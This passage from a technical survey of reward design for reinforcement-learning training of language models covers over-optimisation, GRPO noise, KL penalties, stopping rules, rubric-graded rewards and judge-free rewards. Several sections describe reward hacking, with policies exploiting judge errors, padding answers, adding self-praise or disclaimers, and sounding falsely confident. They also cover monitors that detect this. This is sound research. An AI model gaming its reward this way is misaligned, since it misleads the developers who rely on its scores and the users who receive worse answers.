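The smaller of the two sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy can't improve real quality, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. More data raises the limit only slowly. By this formula, increasing DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs tenfold would raise the achievable gain by about 10%.

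Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted well, though for their smallest reward model it did no better than log M itself. They either picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 sampled responses (best-of-n) or reweighted the samples to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so developers can't convert log M directly into a number of steps. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.

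### When small differences count in full

GRPO scales up small differences in score, which adds a problem that Gao and colleagues' PPO runs did not have. Suppose eight of the sixteen poems in a group score 7.00 and the other eight score 7.02. The mean is 7.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the first eight get an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The advantages would be the same if a verifier had marked eight answers wrong and eight right.

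*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each reward as true quality plus noise. Under this description, noise can account for more of the variance in scores as training continues. For example, the true quality of a group of poems might at first have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the reward model's noise one of 0.1, so that noise accounts for 10% of the variance. If the policy later writes more uniform poems, and the spread in true quality shrinks to 0.05 while the noise stays the same, noise accounts for 80%. GRPO scales the scores in both groups to the same spread, so the later updates are as large as the earlier ones but mostly follow noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on this error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

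One remedy is to subtract the mean but skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats that division as the essential difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Without it, the poems get advantages of only −0.01 and +0.01, while the verifier's evenly split group gets −0.5 and +0.5. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division improved chat benchmark scores and the variety of responses when the reward came from a preference model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. But developers who mix two kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did, then have to put them on a common scale themselves.

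*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, reports a training failure but describes it as a worst case. It calculates that dividing by the standard deviation can give one person's vote the same weight as the votes of all 40 people in a sample. In one run, the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a different model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output, and dividing by the standard deviation even improved its results.

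Two features of R1's training could make small differences in reward matter. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage. A lower temperature tends to make the responses in a group more alike. DeepSeek also added the bonus for keeping the reasoning in one language directly to the reward, so two foreign words in every hundred lower the reward by 0.02, enough to cancel the difference between the two groups of poems. DeepSeek does not give noise as a reason for its limit on training steps, and nobody has measured how much noise affected R1.

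### Other ways to hold the policy back

How much one step can change a model depends on the training settings. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used a clipping value of 10 instead of the usual 0.2, which raised the ceiling on a token's new probability from 1.2 times its old value to 11 times. A limit of 400 steps therefore can't be compared directly with later developers' schedules. The starting model also matters. For the same number of steps, Wang and colleagues found far more reward hacking when training started from an SFT model than when it started from a distilled one.

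A KL penalty directly limits the policy's distance from the reference model, but DeepSeek's was too weak to have much effect. A response whose probability had doubled incurred a penalty of only 0.00019, against typical advantages of around 1. In R1's first stage, DeepSeek also reset the reference model every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counted the distance the policy had already covered. Such resets suit training with a verifier, but they leave no lasting protection against a flawed reward model. DeepSeek writes that the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If it kept the resets, one would have come at step 1,600, three quarters of the way through the preference phase.

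A stronger penalty with a fixed reference model might not have helped much either. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the reference reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the run level off sooner, much like stopping it early, but it also raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A penalty still has a practical advantage because it limits distance even if a change of settings makes each step larger.

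Developers can also retrain the reward model partway through, using new labels on the policy's latest responses, so that it again scores responses similar to its training data. In the invented example, four stretches of d = 2.6, each with a newly trained reward model, would add up to a reward of 7.4, compared with 3.1 for one stretch of the same total length. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances add up, but they did not test it. DeepSeek cited the resources needed for retraining as a reason to avoid neural reward models in R1-Zero.

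An ensemble uses several reward models and gives the policy a cautious summary of their scores, such as the lowest. If four models score a poem at about 7 and a fifth gives it 4, the policy receives 4, so exploiting a flaw in only some of the models doesn't raise its reward. Aouad and colleagues write that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, but according to the title of a paper they cite by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members share, and reward models trained on V3's verdicts would probably share many. For R1, each additional member would also have been another model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

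### Knowing when to stop

All of these methods require developers to choose a number of steps, a penalty or a degree of caution. Gao and colleagues could see where the reference reward peaked because they had built it themselves. DeepSeek had no such measure for poems, and it could not detect the problem from the reward it was maximising, which keeps rising past the peak.

Automatic tests can at least reveal damage to other skills. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training runs based on scores from separate evaluations. On a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were hacking, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The simpler rules in the comparison, which stopped runs at a fixed point or when the loss levelled off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many hacking ones. Nobody has yet tried the method on real training runs.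 It also works only as well as its evaluations, and a programming test, for example, can miss a decline in the model's poetry.

For writing, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the model with human judgments that played no part in training. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 points, enough to tell a 55% win rate from an even split. Checking a 400-step run every 50 steps would take 3,200 comparisons, whereas R1's preference phase needed up to 204,800 rewards. People can therefore compare versions of the model even when they could never score every poem in training. They also don't have to find the exact peak, because by Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times the best distance keeps at least about 95% of the gain. Researchers have also proposed a stopping signal based on log-probabilities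 that doesn't require human readers.

Readers are less useful for judging factual answers, because a confident wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Developers can instead hold out questions with known answers from training, and track errors and abstentions on them separately as training continues. If the error rate climbs while the preference reward is still rising, the policy has probably learned to sound confident. Developers can then go back to an earlier version.

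## Can a model grading against a written checklist replace the verifier?

R1's reward model gave each response a single score, with no record of the reasons for it. Many researchers now have a judge model grade each response against a rubric instead.

A rubric replaces one vague question about quality with many narrow ones. A model may be unreliable at judging how good a poem is, but it can usually tell whether the poem ends with the requested words. The method works only if the model answers the narrow questions correctly and the questions together cover what matters. Either condition can fail independently.

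### From criteria to a score

Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. But training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts, so language models write most training rubrics. In RubricHub, a large collection of generated rubrics, a medical prompt has about 30 criteria on average. One rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It reasonably requires the peak age of two to three years, but it also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", which is less reasonable.

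Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An invented rubric for the tentacles poem might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "was tentacles all along" | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Keeps a regular metre | 3 | No | 0 |
| Describes a particular place | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Mentions tentacles before the last line | −4 | No | 4 |

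The judge receives the request, the response and all the criteria in one message, and returns a short explanation and a yes or no for each criterion. For a fault, "no" is the good verdict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

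The poem earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. If the judge wrongly credits the metre as well, the score rises to 14/14, or 1.

GRPO can turn that one mistake into a strong update. Suppose all 16 poems in a group deserve 11/14 and the judge wrongly scores one higher. That poem gets the same advantage, +3.87, as the only correct answer among 16 to a mathematics problem. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many prompts. But if the judge regularly accepts, say, any poem with short lines as metrical, the policy will write more poems with short lines.

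HealthBench instead subtracts the weights of faults committed and divides by the total of the positive weights only, so the same poem would score 7/10. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and scale. GRPO removes both, so training with either formula would produce the same advantages.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that answer-graded RL is a special case of rubric-graded RL. If a rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 1, is whether the response matches the known answer, the rubric score is the verifier's reward. Other rubrics don't inherit the verifier's reliability, because a language model has to interpret the written criteria instead of a program comparing two answers.

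Many criteria already supply the relevant fact, so the judge only has to find it in the response. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria that supply a specific statement, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, carried 49% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to work out for itself whether something is true carried 3.6%.

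Rubrics are therefore of limited use for questions whose answers the rubric's writer doesn't know. The criterion "names Michio Sugeno" lets the judge check a response about who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, but only someone who knows the winner can write it. If the criterion is instead "names the correct winner", the judge has to guess, as V3 did when it compared responses for R1's reward model.

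### What training on rubrics gains

*Rubrics as Rewards* argues that weighted criteria let a reward cover both objective and subjective qualities in tasks where checking a final answer isn't enough. Rubrics can also help when there is a final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes work that penalises faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. This addresses Kambhampati's complaint about rewarding dead ends. The survey also cites a study that used a verifier for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that combining them worked better than using either reward alone.

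Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested rubrics on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had a language model write a rubric for each prompt and trained three small models with GRPO. In one version, the language model wrote the rubric directly from the prompt. In another, it also tried to cheat its own rubric and repaired the weaknesses it found. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores and style-corrected Arena-Hard scores.

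| Policy | AlpacaEval, before | Direct rubrics | Repaired rubrics | Arena-Hard, before | Direct rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 75.6 |

Every score rose, but the direct rubrics added only 0.4 to 2.6 points, while the repaired ones added 2.5 to 8.7, so a carelessly written rubric evidently helps little. All the alternatives compared were also rubrics, so the results don't show whether a checklist beats an ordinary reward model on the same prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the final responses, and the smaller, related GPT-4.1-mini marked responses against the rubrics, so part of the gain may reflect preferences common to both models.

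### When the judge misreads the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their study to separate real improvement from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or science) and judge (weak or strong), with all other settings the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs far more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the responses against the same rubrics. The panel never supplied a reward, so a gap between its score and the training score comes from how the judges apply the criteria.

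The two training judges differed before training began. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, compared with about 8% for the strong judge. Most of the weak judge's errors were giving credit wrongly, which it did on 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new progress was false. The rise was about the same for policies with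 14 and 32 billion parameters, so small policy size alone does not explain it.

Part of that rise may occur because real improvements become rarer, so a judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if the policy has not learned to cause them. But the panel's score also fell late in the weak medical run, from about 0.38 to 0.36, while the training score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models.

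HealthBench gave the researchers a further check, because it has its own prompts, its own rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1.

| Step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its scores give 19%. The policy still finished well above its starting point, so training with a weak judge was much better than no training on this benchmark. The strong run was ahead by step 200 and roughly held its gains to the end.

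The judges' mistakes fall into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge read a claim into the response that was not there, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge reduces all three types without eliminating any. Splitting compound criteria might help with the first group, though the study did not test that.

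The panel is not a perfect standard either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge, and some of the strong judge's 15 to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

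#### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that a run had stopped improving. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Then they calculated how probable those responses were under the policy with the rubric and without it:

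gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If a response averages −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training score didn't help locate the panel score's peak, since it was always highest at or near the end. However, the choice of stopping point made only a modest difference. In the weak medical runs at all three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training score's peak.

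In the same measurements, the starting model's responses scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric. After hundreds of training steps with the weak judge, the policy reached only about 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The starting model could already meet most of the criteria when shown them, so training seems largely to have taught it to guess what they would be.

#### Finding a judge's hidden tastes

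Some judges also reward features that no criterion mentions, such as confident self-praise. Real judges have many such biases, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored the response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature. The researchers could then see exactly when the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to optimise for the bonus at the expense of the rubric.

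The experiments covered four features on each of two datasets, one of health questions and one of detailed instructions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. On health questions, it began at step 68 for blessing phrases, step 91 for certain words and step 460 for self-praise. On instructions, it began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a special format and step 478 for self-praise. A limit of 400 steps would have avoided self-praise on both datasets, but not the other four hacks.

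Features spread fastest when good responses already tended to contain them. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a health response contained blessing phrases were about the same whether or not it succeeded at its task. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. GRPO reinforces a useless phrase in a good answer along with the rest of the answer. This explanation is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it.

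The damage could be large and easy to miss. Training on health questions with an unaltered judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. In the instruction run, the bonus cut the score on a strict instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. Developers who watched only Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, would have missed this drop because the Arena-Hard score barely moved, from 10.3 to 10.5.

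To catch such problems, Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early responses with late ones, and searches for the step at which a suspicious pattern took hold. It had access to the total scores but not the hidden bonus. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six.

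Each of the six test runs had one added feature and contained hacking, so the results show how well the agent identifies when a problem began, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. The agent only reports the problem, so developers still have to return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the judge.

#### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a judge's mistake most easily if the same criterion counts towards the reward at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. If the metre criterion is removed from the tentacles rubric, the honest poem and the wrongly credited one both score 11/11, so the mistake adds no reward on that step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. The judge still marks every criterion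 in a single call, so the method needs no extra compute.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check the results on benchmarks with different rubrics. The table shows the average score that Sonnet, the stronger judge, gave between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard, no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
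|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped at every model size on ResearchQA, a set of science questions. The medical gains are much less certain. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical setting with 50% dropout twice. The run in the table scored 26.2, which is the basis for the paper's headline gain of three points. The other scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. This three-point gap between identical runs is as large as the headline gain and larger than every other medical gain in the table. It also casts doubt on the paper's finding that giving more weight to the most informative criteria is harmful, since the run that did so trailed ordinary training by only 1.2 points.

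Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping an ordinary run near its peak would have given a much higher score than continuing with dropout to step 600. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell where the peak is.

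Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If two criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, though the largest gain again depends on which repeated runs one compares.

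### When the rubric leaves things out

Yang, Guo and colleagues' stronger judge also grades against a rubric, so it can't catch a flaw that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such flaws by having their panel of three models compare responses from before and after training with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the earlier response on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

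The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more false claims. The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Adding a disclaimer is an easy way to earn points, and the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 26% to 60%. It is much harder to write criteria for every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they present the link between the rubrics' weighting and these changes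 as a correlation.

A stronger judge reduced the harm but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The log-probability signal would not have revealed this problem, because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. It kept improving until the end of the runs with the strong judge.

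But the preference for the untrained model may be overstated. The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 and a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of the decided cases. No doctors or patients compared the responses, so it is unclear which model people would choose.

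Omissions from a rubric are probably a worse problem for creative writing. A medical rubric can list facts that a good answer needs, but the qualities that make a poem good are hard to name in advance. Training on rubrics for other tasks may also reduce writing ability. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, the run on health questions with no added bonus lowered the score on the WritingBench benchmark from 4.5 to 4.1.

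#### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* repairs rubrics by searching for omissions before the policy can exploit them. An attacking model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. The judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect matters. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad response fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

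In one of the paper's examples, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from having the attacker write out a flawed response. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

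That still leaves almost a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order or tied. A language model also decides which defects are serious, so the rubric will omit any flaw the model overlooks. In the training runs, policies trained with repaired rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures, including all those corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. "Indirect" is fair, because they did not track a reference reward during training to see whether it began to fall.

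#### Keeping kinds of failure apart

A weighted sum can also hide a decisive failure behind many small successes. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in web applications, which can appear to meet most of their requirements and still not run. Its reward has levels, so extra features can't make up for an application that doesn't work. An application with an invalid format or broken source code gets 0, one that would fail when run gets 0.1, and only one that passes both checks earns between 0.2 and 1 according to its rubric.

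The judge also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. If a response has a negative advantage, the tokens in that code get three times the usual weight in training, and those in closely related code get 1.5 times. If a response has a positive advantage despite some faults, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and the rest of the response gets slightly more.

Jin and colleagues tested each part on Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model from Ant Group. The scores are pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small interactive applications.

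| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.9% |
| Reward of 1 only if every criterion is met | 27.0% |
| Reward with levels | 33.0% |
| Reward with levels, plus extra weight on faulty code | 41.3% |

The all-or-nothing reward barely improved results, probably because few applications met every criterion and most groups received only zeros. Training that penalised faulty code in every response, even the better ones, scored 37.0%, so the extra weight worked best when it depended on how the responses compared.

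Pass rates rose in five of the six types of application but fell from 31.6% to 24.1% for tools. The judge inferred how each application would behave from its source code instead of operating it in a browser, so it could misread a program just as other judges misread an essay. Jin and colleagues measured final performance rather than reward hacking. Their method also depends on failures that somebody can rank and locate, such as a broken button caused by a particular line of code. A poem's weakness may not be traceable to any particular word.

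## Can a reward be built without any judge?

Judges misread rubrics and miss whatever the rubrics leave out, so some researchers have tried to remove the judge. They take the reward from a reference text, patterns in the policy's own responses, or a game whose result a program can check.

### Making a known answer more likely

Many datasets pair a question with a reference answer, but a program can't always recognise the same answer in different words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison with a method called VeriFree. (They are not the LIMA researchers with the same surnames.) The policy writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The training program then adds the reference answer and calculates how probable the policy finds it:

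reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

The reference answer to the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award is Michio Sugeno. Suppose the policy gives his name a 40% chance after reasoning about pioneers of fuzzy systems, and a 5% chance after reasoning about pioneers of deep learning. VeriFree gives the two pieces of reasoning rewards of 0.40 and 0.05. A verifier would give each a 1 or a 0, depending on which name the policy produced, but over many tries its rewards would also average 0.40 and 0.05. So if only one wording of the answer is correct, VeriFree has the same objective as answer-graded RL. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are also no noisier than those of answer-graded RL, and usually less noisy.

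VeriFree also trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable, in proportion to the reward. If the policy wrongly concludes that 7 apples are left when the reference answer is 6, some earlier methods would still train it at full strength to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree barely does so, because the policy gives "6" a low probability after that argument, which makes the reward small.

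The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. A program can mark the answers. The verifier in the third column is a small language model, as in Yin and colleagues' Web runs.

| Starting model | Before training | With the verifier | With VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
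| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

The two methods did about equally well. VeriFree can replace the model that compares answers, but it still needs the answer key.

### Why this suits short answers better than poems

Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token poem a 50% chance, the poem's probability is about 8 × 10^−31. Better reasoning that raises each token's chance to 55% makes the poem almost 14,000 times as likely, but the reward is still practically zero. VeriFree does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so tiny rewards produce almost no update. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that methods like VeriFree make no progress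 on long answers for this reason.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55, so a single unexpected synonym matters much less. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and replaces negative results with zero. The subtraction alone would have no effect under GRPO, but the cut-off at zero gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the answer less likely.

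After this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6% after training with a rule-based verifier and 49.4% after training with VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues ran themselves. Language models graded some of the responses, but these benchmarks have known correct answers to compare them with.

Taking the logarithm also solves the problem of vanishing probabilities. In the 100-token poem example, better reasoning raises the log-probability from −69 to −60, which is a usable difference. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* finds that log-probability is the only reward in this family that performs well on both short and long answers. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' report that earlier log-based methods consistently did worse than a verifier. Another method, NOVER, ranks the responses in a group by how well each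 one's reasoning predicts the reference, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

These changes fix the arithmetic, but the reward still measures how well the reasoning leads to one particular text. A policy that concludes "1.6" may lose some reward if the reference is "8/5", but this is a small problem for short answers, and Zhou and colleagues gained only slightly by adding equivalent answers to the training data. The problem is much larger for poems. If the reference is DeepSeek's poem about divers seeking pearls and gold, a plan for a poem about a lighthouse keeper makes that text less likely, so the plan would earn a low reward even if it led to a better poem.

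### A reference reward for fiction

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, nevertheless used a reference reward to train a model on novels. They gave the policy much of what the author had already decided, including a sketch of the whole story, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The policy reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then measured how much the plan helped it predict the chapter that the author actually wrote:

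improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100%

If the plan lowers the real chapter's perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. The reward is 1 for an improvement of 2% or more and 0 for one below 0.05%. Perplexity is averaged per token, so a long chapter doesn't drive the reward to zero. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average.

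The training data came from 22 recent books. People compared pairs of chapters and preferred those based on the trained model's plans on almost every measure, and more strongly for science fiction and fantasy. Their judgments are better evidence than a language model's verdict. But the frozen model wrote the chapters, so training improved the planning rather than the prose. The synopsis, which averaged 7% of the chapter's length, also ruled out most other plots, while a request for a poem about tentacles leaves far more open.

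The method assumes that a plan that makes a published chapter more predictable also leads to better new chapters. It needs good human writing, but nobody has to grade the policy's attempts.

On a factual question, such as who won the award, a reference reward can help only if the trainers know the answer, but it may help even when the policy doesn't. All sixteen sampled names may be wrong, yet the policy may give the correct one, Sugeno, a probability of 0.1% after one piece of reasoning and 0.3% after another. Training can use that difference, although it may be mostly noise.

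### Letting the majority decide

TTRL (Zuo et al., 2025) trains a policy without an answer key. The policy answers a question many times, and the most common answer becomes the key. Only responses that match it get a reward.

If the policy gives the correct answer, Sugeno, in 60% of its responses and Schmidhuber in the other 40%, the majority of 15 responses is right 79% of the time, but only 21% of the time if the percentages are reversed. TTRL therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer the policy already favours, and relies on that answer usually being correct.

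Suppose 9 of 16 responses name Schmidhuber, 5 name Sugeno, who is the correct answer, and 2 name other people. The majority vote makes Schmidhuber the answer key. The nine wrong responses each get an advantage of +0.88, and the five correct ones each get −1.13. After the update, the policy is more likely to name Schmidhuber, so the next vote is likely to be more lopsided. Once all sixteen responses name Schmidhuber, learning stops and the policy keeps giving the wrong name.

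The assumption often holds in mathematics. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on past AIME problems, using several different rewards. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.5% |
| Correct final answer | 71.7% |
| Agreement with the majority (TTRL) | 71.1% |
| Low uncertainty (EMPO) | 71.5% |
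| Structure of the reasoning (SARL) | 72.2% |

TTRL did almost as well as training with the correct answers, using a vote instead of a judge to set the reward. The tests had definite answers, and mathematical mistakes can lead to many different wrong numbers, which split the vote. A false belief about an award winner is more likely to produce the same wrong name every time, so that name could win the vote.

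TTRL can therefore help when the policy usually gets the answer right but the trainers don't have that answer. It can't help with poems, because no two will match. EMPO rewards the policy for being less uncertain and doesn't need identical answers, but it slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on open-ended requests. Rewarding agreement would also be a poor way to train a model to write stories, because models have already lost much of their variety by this stage.

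### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

SARL, the method in the last row of the table, ignores the answer and looks only at how the reasoning is organised. A program splits the reasoning into steps, and a small language model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups similar steps, so that calculations might form one group and checks another. Each group becomes a point on a map. A line joins two points if a step from one group directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

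reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

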